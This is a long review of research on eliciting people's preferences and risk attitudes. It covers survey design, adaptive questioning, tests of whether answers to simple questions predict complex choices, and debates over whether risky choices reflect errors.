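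A more efficient design can still be better even if it makes people less sensitive to differences in value. In the logit model, when the options are fairly close in value, the precision of the estimated relative weights is proportional to the design's efficiency multiplied by λ², where λ is the person's sensitivity to those differences. A design that would be twice as efficient at the same λ therefore loses its advantage if it lowers λ by 29%, but is still 62% more precise if it lowers λ by 10%. An interviewer would have to pilot both designs to know how much λ falls.

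Two ways to make such surveys easier are level overlap, which means giving both options the same level of some attributes, and colouring the table so that differences stand out. Jonker, Donkers and colleagues tested both in *Effect of Level Overlap and Color Coding on Attribute Non-Attendance*. Attribute non-attendance means ignoring an attribute altogether, which makes the person appear not to care about it.

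| Version of the survey | Dropped out | Attributes considered, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14% | 2 |
| Overlap only | 10% | 3 |
| Colour coding only | 10% | 3 |
| Both | 8% | 4 |

Without overlap, people ignored most of the attributes the survey was supposed to measure. Overlap removes some comparisons from each question, but people considered more attributes over the whole survey with it. A design that would be efficient if people weighed all five attributes loses much of its value if they weigh only two.

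Later health surveys have adopted these methods. In *Public preferences for policies promoting a healthy diet*, every question compared two packages of seven policies, three of which were the same in both. The survey marked differences in shades of purple because earlier work suggested that purple doesn't steer people towards a particular answer. The plan for *Patient preferences for inflammatory bowel disease treatments* covered 14 attributes but showed only four in each question. It cites earlier findings that overlap also makes choices more consistent.

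Overlap, which gives two options the same level of an attribute, relies on preferential independence, the condition that the shared level doesn't affect the choice. An interviewer who uses overlap should therefore vary the shared level across questions.

### Adaptive questions about risk

Economists have used the same loop to measure attitudes to risk and delay. The method in *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) starts with a model of preferences and a probability for each possible value of its parameters. A computer then picks the most informative question for each participant, updates the probabilities after the answer, and repeats.

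For instance, suppose a person's utility for money is x^α, and α could be 0.50, 0.75, 1.00 or 1.25. A 50% chance of $100 is then worth about $25, $40, $50 or $57 to her. Offering her a sure $45 splits the four possibilities evenly. If she takes it, the two lower values become more likely, and offering a sure $32 next would help separate them. If she refuses it, the computer might offer $54. With a standard price list, she would have had to answer for every amount from $5 to $95, and most of those answers would have added no new information.

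In simulations, DOSE estimated people's preferences about twice as accurately as established methods. Chapman and colleagues also used it in a representative survey of 2,000 people in the United States, with real payments, and report that it was faster than the other methods and gave more accurate and more stable estimates. It also showed a stronger relationship between risk aversion and cognitive ability. Random measurement error weakens observed relationships, so a more accurate method should find a stronger one. This isn't proof of accuracy, because people with lower cognitive ability may also make more errors, and a method that counts those errors as risk aversion would produce the same relationship.

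Better measurement can also change conclusions about people's preferences. In *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population* (2018), the same researchers used DOSE to study how people weigh losses against gains of the same size. Earlier studies, mostly of students, had found that a large majority give losses more weight. DOSE classified about half of the US population as loss tolerant, meaning that they give losses less weight than gains. The earlier studies also sampled a different population, so the method may not account for the whole change.

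Adaptive questions have two weaknesses that fixed lists do not. First, DOSE chooses questions using a particular model of preferences, and if that model is wrong, the questions it skips may be the ones that would have revealed the mistake. Asking a few randomly chosen questions at the end of the interview would help check the model. Second, adaptive questions can reward dishonest answers when the choices involve real payments. In the example, a woman who refuses $45 is offered $54 next, so she could gain by pretending to like risk more than she does. Few people are likely to work this out during a short survey, but an interviewer can remove the incentive by listing all the possible questions before the interview starts and choosing then which one will determine the payment.

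### Information per second

Recent work has tried to measure the burden of a question instead of assuming it. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, divide a question's expected information by the time it takes to answer. This can rank a less informative question first. A question that provides 0.3 bits in 4 seconds ranks above one that provides 0.5 bits in 10 seconds, because over 40 seconds the first type would provide up to 3 bits and the second at most 2. Dividing by time doesn't tell an interviewer when to stop, since some question always has the highest rate. To decide that, she still needs to subtract a penalty for each question's burden from its expected information.

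The task was to teach a computer which words people find positive and which negative. A person could label one word, pick the most positive or negative word from a list and label it, or rank the whole list and mark where the positive words end. The researchers timed people recruited online, 83 for picking and 63 for ranking. Picking took about 4 seconds plus 0.63 seconds per word, while ranking took about 4.4 seconds per word. They then simulated how many questions the computer would need to classify 75% of words correctly.

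| Question | Time per question | Questions needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 seconds | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick from four words and label | 6.5 seconds | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark the boundary | 17.3 seconds | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs by far the fewest questions, but it takes slightly longer in total than picking. Both take much less time than labelling, because a label provides at most one bit however long the person thinks. The researchers estimate that picking yields the most information per second with lists of three words, and ranking with lists of ten, the longest they considered. When they assumed different response times, the best question became picking from two words, so these figures apply only to one task and one screen layout.

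The times came from people, but the answers in the learning experiments came from simulated annotators, which judge words as accurately in a list of ten as in a list of two. Real people may get careless after ranking many lists of ten. If they do, long rankings will provide less information per second than estimated.

In *Query-Based Committee Selection*, Zimet, Alouf-Heffetz and Talmon (2026) try to derive the effort a question requires from general principles. They consider voters who sort candidates into ranked groups, and propose rules that any measure of effort should satisfy. For example, splitting ten candidates into a better and a worse half should take more effort than naming a favourite. One formula that satisfies their rules multiplies the number of candidates by the number of groups, then reduces the result if the groups are unequal in size. It gives a score of 20 for the split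 and 16.8 for naming a favourite. In simulated elections, the best strategy was to have voters split the candidates into groups and then split those groups again.

Nobody has checked these effort estimates against real voters. Under the formula, naming a favourite out of ten takes about four times as much effort as naming one out of two. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues found that people took only about twice as long to pick from ten words as from two. The tasks differ, and time isn't the same as effort, but if the formula overstates the effort of longer lists, an interviewer who relies on it would ask too many questions with short lists.

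### Questions that people skip

People can also avoid the burden by not answering. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (Fukuda and Inoue, 2026) estimates what share of a population would choose each of several products. Each question can list all the products or only some of them. A longer list provides more information if people answer, but more of them may skip it. The method therefore multiplies each question's information gain by the probability of a response. A question that provides 1.2 bits but is answered by 40% of people has an expected gain of 0.48 bits, while one that provides 0.7 bits and is answered by 90% has an expected gain of 0.63 bits. The system estimates the response rate for each list length as the survey goes on.

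They simulated a survey with seven products and 100 questions. The table shows the squared error in the estimated shares at the end.

| How the system chose questions | Squared error |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.0130 |
| Information gain | 0.0152 |
| Information gain × probability of a response | 0.0119 |

Choosing questions only to maximise information gain worked less well than choosing them at random, because it did not account for the chance that nobody would answer. Accounting for non-response made the error 22% smaller than with information gain alone, but only 9% smaller than with random questions. The respondents were simulated, and the size of these differences depends on the response rates the researchers assumed.

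The method treats a skipped question as if the interviewer had never asked it. That is reasonable if people skip at random, for instance because they are busy. But people may skip more often when they like several products about equally or dislike them all. The remaining answers would then come mostly from people with a clear favourite, and the survey would overstate how strongly the population prefers the leading product. Asking more questions of the same kind wouldn't correct this. The interviewer could instead ask some of the people who skipped a short, easy question and check whether their favourites differ from everyone else's.

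## Testing whether simple answers predict complex choices

Researchers usually judge a method of asking questions by how consistent the answers are or how few questions it needs. A method can do well on both measures without helping the interviewer learn about the harder decisions they want to understand. Preferences inferred from simple questions are faithful if they match the person's preferences in complex cases. The interviewer can test this by using the inferred preferences to predict complex choices the person hasn't made yet.

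### A sound test

The test has four steps:

1. Ask simple questions and fit a model of the person's preferences to the answers.
2. Record a prediction for each of a set of complex choices that the person has not seen.
3. Ask the complex questions twice, several days apart, with the options in a different order.
4. Compare the share of correct predictions with how often the person's own two answers agree.

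Predictive accuracy is hard to interpret without a comparison. Suppose an interviewer uses a man's answers to simple questions to predict his choices between complete job offers, and she is right 72% of the time. If she could have reached 65% by assuming that everyone takes the better-paid job, his answers added only 7 points. If the same kind of model reaches 80% when she fits it to other complex choices he made, relying on simple questions lowered her accuracy by 8 points. The remaining 20% of errors come from noise in his choices or from a model that doesn't match how he chooses.

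The complex questions should resemble the decisions that matter, including the close ones. If one job is plainly better in most of the pairs, almost any method will look accurate. The interviewer also needs to ask many questions to measure how accurately the method predicts one person's choices. With 40 choices and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way.

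### The highest accuracy anyone could reach

No model can predict a random slip, so the man's own inconsistency sets a ceiling. Suppose he errs with the same probability e on every question, independently each time. Then

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Someone who knew his preferences perfectly would predict a share 1 − e of his choices. Solving the equation for that share gives

ceiling = [1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)] / 2

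If a respondent's two answers to the same question agree 75% of the time, each answer has a 14.6% chance of being an error, and predictions of his answers can be at most 85% accurate. This maximum is higher than the agreement rate because an error in either answer can make the two disagree, while a prediction based on perfect knowledge of his preferences fails only when the one answer it predicts is an error.

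Errors are rarely equal across questions, and unequal errors lower the ceiling. Suppose the man answers half the questions without error and guesses on the other half. His answers still agree 75% of the time, but perfect knowledge of his preferences now predicts only 75% of his choices. These two cases are the extremes:

| Agreement between repeated answers | Ceiling if every question is equally error-prone | Ceiling if he either knows or guesses |
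|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 90% |
| 75% | 85% | 75% |
| 60% | 72% | 60% |

A model with 76% accuracy could therefore be far from perfect or about as good as possible, depending on how the errors are spread. The interviewer can narrow the range by repeating some questions more than twice. If the man remembers his first answers and copies them, his answers will agree too often and the calculated ceiling will be too high.

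### Why the pattern of misses matters

Total accuracy can hide a serious failure. Suppose the man faces 1,000 choices between job offers, and in 50 of them the offer that the model favours combines night shifts with a long commute. He would accept either alone but not both. The model adds up his separate answers about each, so it gets his preference wrong in all 50. If it is right about his preferences everywhere else and he chooses against his preference 14.6% of the time, it predicts 85% of the other 950 choices and 15% of these 50. Its total accuracy is 82%, close to the ceiling of 85%, but it would give him bad advice in all 50 choices that involve the combination.

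Asking him each question twice reveals the problem. Where the model is right about his preference, both his answers contradict its prediction only when he slips twice, which happens about 2% of the time. That produces about 20 double misses in the 950 ordinary choices, compared with about 36 in the 50 affected ones. An interviewer who lists the double misses and looks for what they have in common will soon notice the night shifts and the commutes.

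If the prediction misses twice, that shows only that the man's answer to the complex question reliably differs from it. The question's complexity may have biased him, or the combination may matter to him as a whole. The test doesn't show which answer should count.

### Simple and complex measures of risk

Economists have compared two popular measures of risk aversion that differ in complexity. Charles Holt and Susan Laury's measure is a list of ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, with the chance of the higher prize rising from row to row. Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman's measure is a single choice among six gambles, each with a 50% chance of the higher prize. For example, one gamble might pay either $52 or $16.

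In a study that economists published in 2010, Canadians completed both measures and took a numeracy test. The ten-row list gave more accurate predictions overall, but people's answers to it were noisier. Among people with weak number skills, the single choice predicted about as well as the list, with less noise. When the researchers left out the list's first four rows and its last row, accuracy fell to 74% for the whole group and 63% for people with weak number skills.

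The results suggest that an interviewer should match the difficulty of a measure to the person answering it. They don't show that either measure predicts more complex choices, because the predictions were only about choices within each measure. Also, everyone made the single choice first, so the order may have affected the noise.

Two later online experiments, with 803 people in total, came closer to a proper test. Participants chose one lottery from each of 32 pairs, and the researcher tried to predict those choices from separate measures of risk aversion. One measure was an investment task, in which people decided how much money to keep and how much to put into a gamble with a 50% chance of paying 2.5 times the amount invested.

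| Basis for the prediction | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-row list | 67% | 69% |
| Investment task | 67% | 70% |
| Single choice among six gambles | – | 61% |
| Assume that everyone picks the higher average payoff | 65% | 65% |

Using a person's answers to the list or the investment task improved predictions by only 2 to 5 points over a prediction that ignored the individual. Using the single choice made predictions worse, and the estimates suggest this was because it systematically made people look much too cautious. On a scale where zero means no risk aversion, it put the average person at about 1.4, while the 32 lottery choices implied about 0.4.

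The researcher chose the 32 pairs to be informative about risk attitudes, so many of them were probably close calls that are hard to predict from any measure. Without repeated answers to the same pairs, we can't tell how low the ceiling on prediction accuracy was. If it was 85%, the investment task closed about a quarter of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling in the second experiment.

### Do different measures find the same preference?

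If a person has one attitude to risk, different measures of it should agree. In *The risk elicitation puzzle*, Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 people in Basel and Berlin six tasks with real payments. In some tasks, people chose between stated lotteries. In others, they pumped up a balloon that could burst or turned over cards until they stopped or hit a loss. The share counted as risk seeking ranged from 0% in the balloon task to 79% in the card game.

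People's rankings by caution on one task only weakly predicted their rankings on another, with correlations from 0.06 to 0.34 and a median of 0.11. Pedroni and colleagues also fitted three models of choice to three of the tasks, and the same model fit best on all three tasks for only 17% of people. They conclude that people may construct their risk preferences while answering, using different strategies for different tasks.

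Random error weakens correlations, so it could account for some of this. The observed correlation roughly equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If each task had a reliability of 0.5, a median of 0.11 would imply a true correlation of 0.22, which is still low. Pedroni and colleagues tried to correct for measurement error and got similar results. But economists who studied pension fund members reproduced the disagreement among their risk measures by simulating people who answered half the questions at random.

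*Eliciting risk preferences*, a working paper with over 2,000 subjects, reports fairly stable risk attitudes across the investment task and the single choice among six gambles. But those two measures had no significant correlation in the second online experiment above. The studies differed in population and payoffs, and either difference could have contributed to the conflicting results.

Pedroni and colleagues' tasks differed in much more than complexity. In the balloon task, people have to learn the chance of a burst, and in the card game, they can decide again after each card. The findings are therefore a reason for caution about applying an estimate from one kind of task to another. They are weaker evidence about whether choices between two-outcome lotteries predict choices between similar lotteries with more outcomes.

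Errors can also bias a measure in one direction. Belzil and Jagelka, in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, estimate that ignoring inattention on a more complex but common task biases the median person's measured risk aversion by 50%. Economists in Denmark varied the direction in which random choices would bias the measure, and found that people with less cognitive ability could appear either more or less risk averse depending on the design. The relationship disappeared when they accounted for differences in how randomly people chose.

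### Very complex lotteries

Predictions from simple questions will fail systematically if people decide differently when the options are complex. The experiment that Georgalos and Nabil reanalysed suggests how this could happen. Eighty people made 27 choices among lotteries, then made the same choices again in a different order. All the lotteries had the same average payoff, but some had three outcomes and others were built from 27.

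One of the simple lotteries paid 80, 100 or 150, with chances of 40%, 30% and 30%. A more complex version paid the average of two plays of that lottery, so it had six outcomes, from 80 with a 16% chance to 150 with a 9% chance. Both pay 107 on average, but the complex version is safer because a good play can offset a bad one.

A person whose simple choices show that they like risk should prefer the complex, three-outcome lottery. They will also choose it if they deal with complexity by taking whichever lottery has the smaller chance of its worst outcome, since 16% is less than 40%. This rule and choosing the lottery with the better worst outcome were among the three most common rules in the best-fitting models.

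For 51% of people, a combination of two to five such rules explained the first round of choices better than any of the three expectation-based models. When the researchers fitted each model to two thirds of those choices and predicted the rest, the rules did best for 77.5% of people. They report that the rules best predicted the second round for 70%, but the counts behind that figure add up to 84 people instead of 80. Their breakdown of how people moved between categories gives 65%.

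These percentages may overstate the rules' success. Ten rules can make 627 toolboxes, and each person's best toolbox was compared with just one version of each rival model. Georgalos and Nabil note that someone could count as a toolbox user in both rounds while using different rules each time. If the second round helped determine each person's best toolbox, one of the 627 could easily have predicted that round well by luck.

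The researchers fitted each model to simple and complex choices together, so the comparison also doesn't test whether simple answers predict complex choices. A proper test would fit a model of each person's preferences to their choices between simple lotteries alone, then check whether its predictions got worse as the number of outcomes grew. A full test would also use repeated answers to estimate the highest accuracy any model could reach. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have included all of these steps.

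### Predicting choices between whole products

Market researchers have run a version of the prediction test for decades. In conjoint analysis, they estimate how much each attribute of a product matters to a customer. They usually set aside a few of the customer's choices between whole products, called holdouts, and check how many of them the estimates predict.

Most conjoint studies estimate the weights from judgments of whole products, so the holdout choices resemble the questions that produced the estimates. The more relevant studies start from ratings of single attributes, which market researchers call self-explicated data. In 1997, V. Srinivasan and Chan Su Park used such ratings to predict which jobs business students would take. The ratings alone predicted the students' choices about as well as a method that combined them with judgments of whole job profiles. Oded Netzer and Srinivasan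 later found that an adaptive version of attribute ratings predicted holdout choices of cameras and laptops better than several established methods.

These are the most encouraging results for decomposition, especially the first, because the students' job choices were real. But a method that usually predicts choices among ordinary products can still fail on unusual ones. Few laptops have features that customers value only in combination, so the holdouts rarely test for interactions between attributes. A researcher who suspects an interaction has to design holdouts that include it.

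### Choices about who gets a kidney

Moral choices might be more stable than choices about money because people care about them, or less stable because people seldom have to make them. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In their larger study, the patients differed in years of life to be gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and weight. Each participant could take part in ten sessions of 60 cases over two weeks. Six of the cases appeared twice per session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features varying.

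The researchers define stability as the share of a person's answers that match the answer he gives most often. Among the 52 people they analysed, stability was close to or above 99% in the three cases where nearly everyone agreed on which patient to choose, and between 86% and 88% in the three disputed cases.

So even someone who knew each person's usual answer could predict at most about 86 to 88% of answers in disputed cases. If errors are independent, a stability of 86% means that two answers to the same question agree about 76% of the time. The true limit may be slightly lower, because this definition of stability gives inconsistent people scores that are too high. Someone who answered by tossing a coin 20 times would have an average stability of 59%.

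Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why participants changed their answers. They were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. They also took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice, with a median of 8 seconds compared with 6. Their answers were less stable when their estimated weights implied that the two patients were close in priority.

The number of features on which the patients differed was a poor predictor of how stable people's answers were. In one undisputed case, the patients differed on all five features, as in the disputed cases, yet people's answers were 99% stable. Four of the five features favoured the same patient, so there was little to trade off. This fits Shubatt and Yang's value-dissimilarity ratio, although Boerstler and colleagues did not test that ratio.

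They also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions across all possible pairs of patients. Two linear models of the same person agreed on 83% of pairs on average. Some of the disagreement arose because sixty choices are too few to determine a model exactly, so changing preferences don't explain all of it. Even for an artificial participant that always followed a fixed rule, models from different sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs. Models of different people, each fitted to all of that person's sessions, agreed on 78%.

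Instability is a particular problem for adaptive questions, since an early answer determines which questions come next. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) examined this in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, using simulated people who answered up to 50 questions. They measured how well the learned preferences predicted 1,000 new comparisons.

Adaptive questions usually revealed preferences faster than random ones when those preferences stayed the same. When a simulated person changed their preferences partway through, a Bayesian method recovered well with five features. With ten features and a late change, adaptive questions did no better than random ones and sometimes did worse, because the earlier answers had led the search in the wrong direction.

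The Bayesian method's advantage also depended on the type of noise. It held up even with a lot of noise if the simulated person had fixed weights and made errors when comparing the totals, but when the weights fluctuated from one question to the next, the method helped only if the fluctuations were small. Adaptive methods also lost most of their advantage when the simulated person used if-then rules or cared about many features that the model left out.

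Keswani and colleagues invented the preferences they tested, so they knew the true answers and measured accuracy could reach 100%. An interviewer doesn't know real people's true preferences, so she needs to check the model against their answers to some randomly chosen questions.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

The research non-profit Ought tested decomposition on judgments of truth instead of preference. It hoped people could check complicated work by AI systems if each person examined only a small part. In an experiment reported in 2020, its researchers wrote arguments of one to five steps for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument.

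Combining the participants' verdicts exposed some of the bad arguments, because false claims often needed an implausible step. But participants disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, and the researchers called the method brittle even for these short arguments.

Disagreement matters more when an argument passes only if every step does. If people judge each step correctly 90% of the time, a valid five-step argument passes 59% of the time, and one with a single bad step is rejected 93% of the time. Errors in a weighted sum of attributes partly cancel, but here one mistake is enough to reject a valid argument, so longer valid arguments are rejected more often.

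Asking three people about each step and taking the majority answer would raise the pass rate for valid arguments to 87%, if their errors were independent. It would help much less if people misread a step in the same way because they lacked the same context. In that case, people could judge each step consistently and the judgment of the whole argument would still be wrong.

### How adaptive questions can inflate reliability

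Research on exam marking shows why an interviewer who uses adaptive comparisons still needs the prediction test, even when her software reports a high reliability. In comparative judgment, examiners repeatedly choose the better of two essays, and a statistical model turns their choices into a score for each essay. Adaptive versions pair essays whose current scores are close.

The usual measure of reliability is

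(variance of the estimated scores − average squared error of the scores) / variance of the estimated scores.

In 2015 Tom Bramley, a researcher at the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, simulated this process and found that adaptive pairing inflated the result. Even judges who chose at random could appear substantially reliable.

An adaptive schedule can make random judgments look consistent. Suppose coin flips decide every comparison among eight essays of identical quality. There are three rounds, and after the first, each essay meets another with exactly the same record. One essay always finishes with three wins, three with two, three with one and one with none. No result contradicts any other, so the judgments look like evidence of real differences in quality. If coin flips had decided all 28 possible pairs, the results would fit a single ranking only about once in 6,700 tries. The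 adaptive schedule left out the comparisons that could have revealed the randomness.

The same thing can happen when software pairs jobs, products or robot movements according to the preferences it has inferred so far. Chance differences in early answers affect later pairings, and the estimated values spread apart. The interviewer can check for this by running the procedure twice from the beginning and correlating the two sets of values. For the essays judged by coin toss, the correlation would be close to zero.

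The interviewer should measure both accuracy and self-agreement on the same complex questions, chosen before she sees any of the person's answers. Repeating the adaptively chosen questions instead would reveal random answers, but adaptive methods often select close calls, on which people contradict themselves more than usual. An accuracy ceiling calculated from those questions would be too low for ordinary choices, and a mediocre model might seem to have reached it.

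## Which judgment should count when the two conflict

Suppose a patient's answers about single outcomes imply that she should have an operation. But she refuses when the surgeon describes the whole operation, and again a week later. A better model might have predicted her refusal, but a correct prediction can't show whether she really wants to refuse.

There are four main views about this conflict. One is that the simple answers should count, because complexity distorted her refusal. Another is that the refusal should count, because the operation as a whole may matter to her in a way that its parts do not. A third is that she had no settled preference until someone asked. The fourth is that she should be shown the conflict and allowed to resolve it herself.

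### Blaming complexity

The case for relying on answers to simple questions is that people handle complex ones badly. They contradict themselves more often, and the price they put on a gamble depends on the list of prices they are shown. When people choose a dominated gamble only because the layout of the question hides the better one, few would want to be held to that choice.

Simple questions can also mislead, as they did when people made Tversky and Kahneman's two simultaneous decisions separately. An interviewer who wants to discard an answer to a complex question therefore needs evidence that the complexity distorted that answer. Such evidence is hard to find for attitudes to risk, because a cautious choice and a bold one can both be right.

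Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, avoided this problem by removing the risk. In one task, people valued a set of 100 boxes, of which 90 contained $25 and 10 were empty. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box opened at random. In the other version, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, they would receive the average amount in the 100 boxes, $22.50, for certain. Valuing the mirror at anything other than $22.50 is a mistake, whatever the person thinks about risk.

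The 184 participants in the main experiment overvalued lotteries with a small chance of a gain and undervalued those with a large chance, and the pattern reversed for losses. They made the same errors with the mirrors, about 97% as strongly on average. People with more distorted valuations of mirrors also tended to have more distorted valuations of lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% showed the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a mistake in valuing something complicated, and that policymakers should not treat it as a taste.

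### Did people understand the mirrors?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data in 2025 and attributed the result to confusion. Simonsohn explains on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, that 75% of participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the other 25%, the median valuation of a mirror was at or near its true value, but the median valuations of lotteries still showed the usual pattern.

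Many answers also made no sense under any attitude to risk. About 21% of participants valued a plainly worse option more highly, such as a 10% chance of $25 over a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Among participants who made no comprehension errors, the figure was still 12%.

Oprea (2025) replies in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among people who made no comprehension errors, the mean valuation of mirrors was still distorted in the usual direction, and distortions in mirrors and lotteries were still strongly correlated. The comprehension questions were also meant to teach. People had to correct each mistake before continuing, and the error rate fell by more than half between the first question and the last. Oprea adds that people who made more comprehension errors also had more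 distorted valuations of lotteries, and that confusing mirrors with lotteries would not explain this.

Both sides' figures can be right. Suppose 80% of people value every mirror correctly, and 20% pick a price at random between $0 and $25. The mirror of a 10% chance of $25 is worth $2.50. The median answer is $2.50, but the mean is 0.80 × 2.50 + 0.20 × 12.50 = $4.50. For the mirror of a 90% chance, the median is $22.50 and the mean is $20.50. The means look like people are overweighting small chances and underweighting large ones, although nobody follows a rule that produces this pattern. If the same people also answer the lottery questions at random, the distortions in the two tasks will be correlated.

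This is Simonsohn's main explanation for the correlation, and it resembles the drift towards the middle of a price list in Shubatt and Yang's model. It undermines the claim that people use a particular shortcut in both tasks. But the careless participants' lottery prices are still just as uninformative about their attitudes to risk.

Direct choices avoid this problem, but the evidence from them conflicts. Wu found that people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when choosing lotteries, but not when choosing mirrors. Oprea cites an experiment by the economist Ferdinand Vieider in which people made nearly identical choices over mirrors and lotteries.

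### What the mirrors would show about prospect theory

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that riskless tasks can produce these patterns but rejects the conclusion that many readers drew. Kahneman and Tversky based prospect theory on general features of perception, such as people's sensitivity to changes in brightness or temperature. They expected similar patterns without risk and called some of the theory's consequences normatively unacceptable. Finding the patterns in riskless tasks therefore supports the theory as a description of behaviour.

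Part of the disagreement is about what "preference" means. Economists usually use the word for whatever a person chooses. Oprea explains in a footnote that the paper uses it only for a ranking that should guide decisions about the person's welfare. Wakker agrees that probability weighting is not a preference under that definition, but says Kahneman and Tversky had already taken that view.

For the interviewer, the two economists disagree less than they seem to. Both would object to using a distorted lottery price as a direct guide to what someone wants. Wakker would use prospect theory to estimate and remove the distortion, which works only if the theory accurately describes that person's errors.

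### Three tests with conflicting verdicts

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of detecting choices that don't serve a person's own aims. They call a choice improvable if someone with the same information, full knowledge of the person's aims and perfect powers of calculation would have chosen differently. An improvable choice isn't necessarily a mistake, because a shortcut that saves a lot of effort may be worth a slightly worse result.

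The experiments covered more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. In the main one, 999 people each made 20 choices. Some were ordinary common-ratio problems, such as choosing between $16 for sure and a 50% chance of $30, then between a 20% chance of $16 and a 10% chance of $30. Others were riskless versions in which every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, written as a formula such as 0.5 × $30, and one option was always worth more.

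The researchers then applied the three methods:

- **Checking understanding.** People filled in a table with the chance and payment for each colour of ticket. A wrong entry marked the choice as improvable.
- **Asking about confidence.** People rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. The researchers treated a rating below 50 as a sign that the choice was improvable.
- **Matching patterns.** If a pattern in the risky choices also appeared as an error in the riskless ones, the method attributed both to error. This is the reasoning behind the mirrors.

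The table shows the common-ratio effect under each method, measured as how much the share of people choosing the safer option fell when both chances were scaled down.

| Method | Size of the effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 15 points with a correct table, 8 with an incorrect one | The effect is not due to error |
| Confidence | 19 points with higher confidence, −15 with low confidence | The absence of the effect is due to error |
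| Pattern matching | 17 points in risky choices, 14 in riskless ones | The effect is due to error |

An analyst could therefore have defended or dismissed the same choices by picking one method over another. Checking understanding is the most cautious of the three methods, but in the riskless tasks it failed to flag about a quarter of the wrong choices, even though anyone with a correct table had only to pick the larger of two payments. It probably misses more in risky choices, where people who understand the chances and payoffs must still weigh them against each other.

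### What low confidence means

People can feel unsure about a choice without having made a mistake. A woman who takes a 90% chance of $30 over a sure $26 might say she is 60% confident because she knows she could leave with nothing, even though she would make the same choice again. A man who values the gamble at exactly $26 might say 50%, since neither option is better for him.

Bernheim and colleagues tested this with another 600 people. They described eight reasons for low confidence, with an example of each, and asked them to rate how well each reason explained their least confident choices. Four reasons suggested that the choice could be improved: the person hadn't understood the options, might have misapplied her own criteria, hadn't thought through what she wanted, or had used a doubtful shortcut. The other four did not: there might be more than one reasonable way to weigh the options,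 she might not know how an outcome would feel, the option she chose might turn out badly, or she might be nearly indifferent.

People gave the top rating to a reason that implied room for improvement 22% of the time for risky choices and 52% of the time for riskless ones. For risky choices, they gave it to a reason that didn't imply room for improvement 87% of the time. The two figures for risky choices add up to more than 100% because people could give several reasons the same rating. The most common top reason for these choices, at 50%, was that the chosen option was risky.

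These are people's own accounts of their hesitation, which may be wrong, but the pattern is sensible. When the choice included a sure payment, an estimated 50% of people who took the gamble had low or incomplete confidence mainly because of its risk, compared with 26% of those who took the sure payment. Reasons that did not imply room for improvement still ranked first for 81% of risky choices when a more precise question asked how certain people were that they had made their best decision given their preferences.

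An analyst who discards hesitant answers will therefore discard risky choices more often than safe ones, and the remaining answers will make people look more cautious than they are. Confidence was a much better guide in the riskless tasks, where people who felt surer were more likely to be right. That fits Enke and Shubatt's finding that stated uncertainty tracked mistakes about which lottery paid more on average, though the same rating can mean something else when people choose for themselves.

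### Why the patterns matched

Pattern matching failed for a different reason. Many participants mistook the riskless tasks for risky ones and applied their attitudes to risk. When people filled in the table before choosing, the effect fell to 6 points in riskless tasks but was still 15 in risky ones. In riskless tasks, the effect was 23 points when the table showed that someone had mistaken the task for a risky one, and 4 points otherwise.

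Bernheim and colleagues also ran a version with 1,200 people that followed Oprea's design more closely, using the same display for risky and riskless tasks. Among people who made no comprehension errors, the effect was 16 points in risky tasks and zero in riskless ones. Their effect in the risky tasks was slightly stronger than that of people who made errors. This doesn't fit Oprea's suggestion that comprehension errors mainly reveal low effort, which would produce shortcuts in both kinds of task.

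These results weaken the argument from riskless errors to risky choices, but they don't settle the dispute about lottery prices. Oprea mainly studied the prices people put on lotteries with small or large probabilities, whereas Bernheim and colleagues studied choices and the common-ratio effect. If Shubatt and Yang are right that prices drift in a way that choices don't, error could explain much of the pattern in Oprea's prices but little of the common-ratio effect.

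The results also don't prove that the risky choices were good ones, though they remove one reason for calling those choices errors. Random error could still explain part of the gap, since the researchers set out to study the common-ratio effect itself and did not use it to test expected utility.

### Avoiding complicated lotteries

The same problem of interpretation arises when someone turns down a lottery because it is complicated. In *Complexity aversion in risky choices and valuations*, Oberholzer, Olschewski and Scheibehenne (2024) compared lotteries with two outcomes to lotteries with seven. In their first experiment, they matched each pair on average payoff, spread and skewness (the degree to which the extreme outcomes lie on one side), so those features couldn't explain a preference for the simpler lottery.

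Complexity made people less likely to choose a lottery, but had a smaller and less consistent effect on how they priced one. Oberholzer and colleagues suggest that someone choosing between two lotteries can avoid the effort of doing the arithmetic by taking the simpler one, while someone pricing a complex lottery has to think about it anyway. People who spent a larger share of their time looking at the complex lottery were less affected by its complexity, but decision speed, the other measure of effort, didn't predict the effect.

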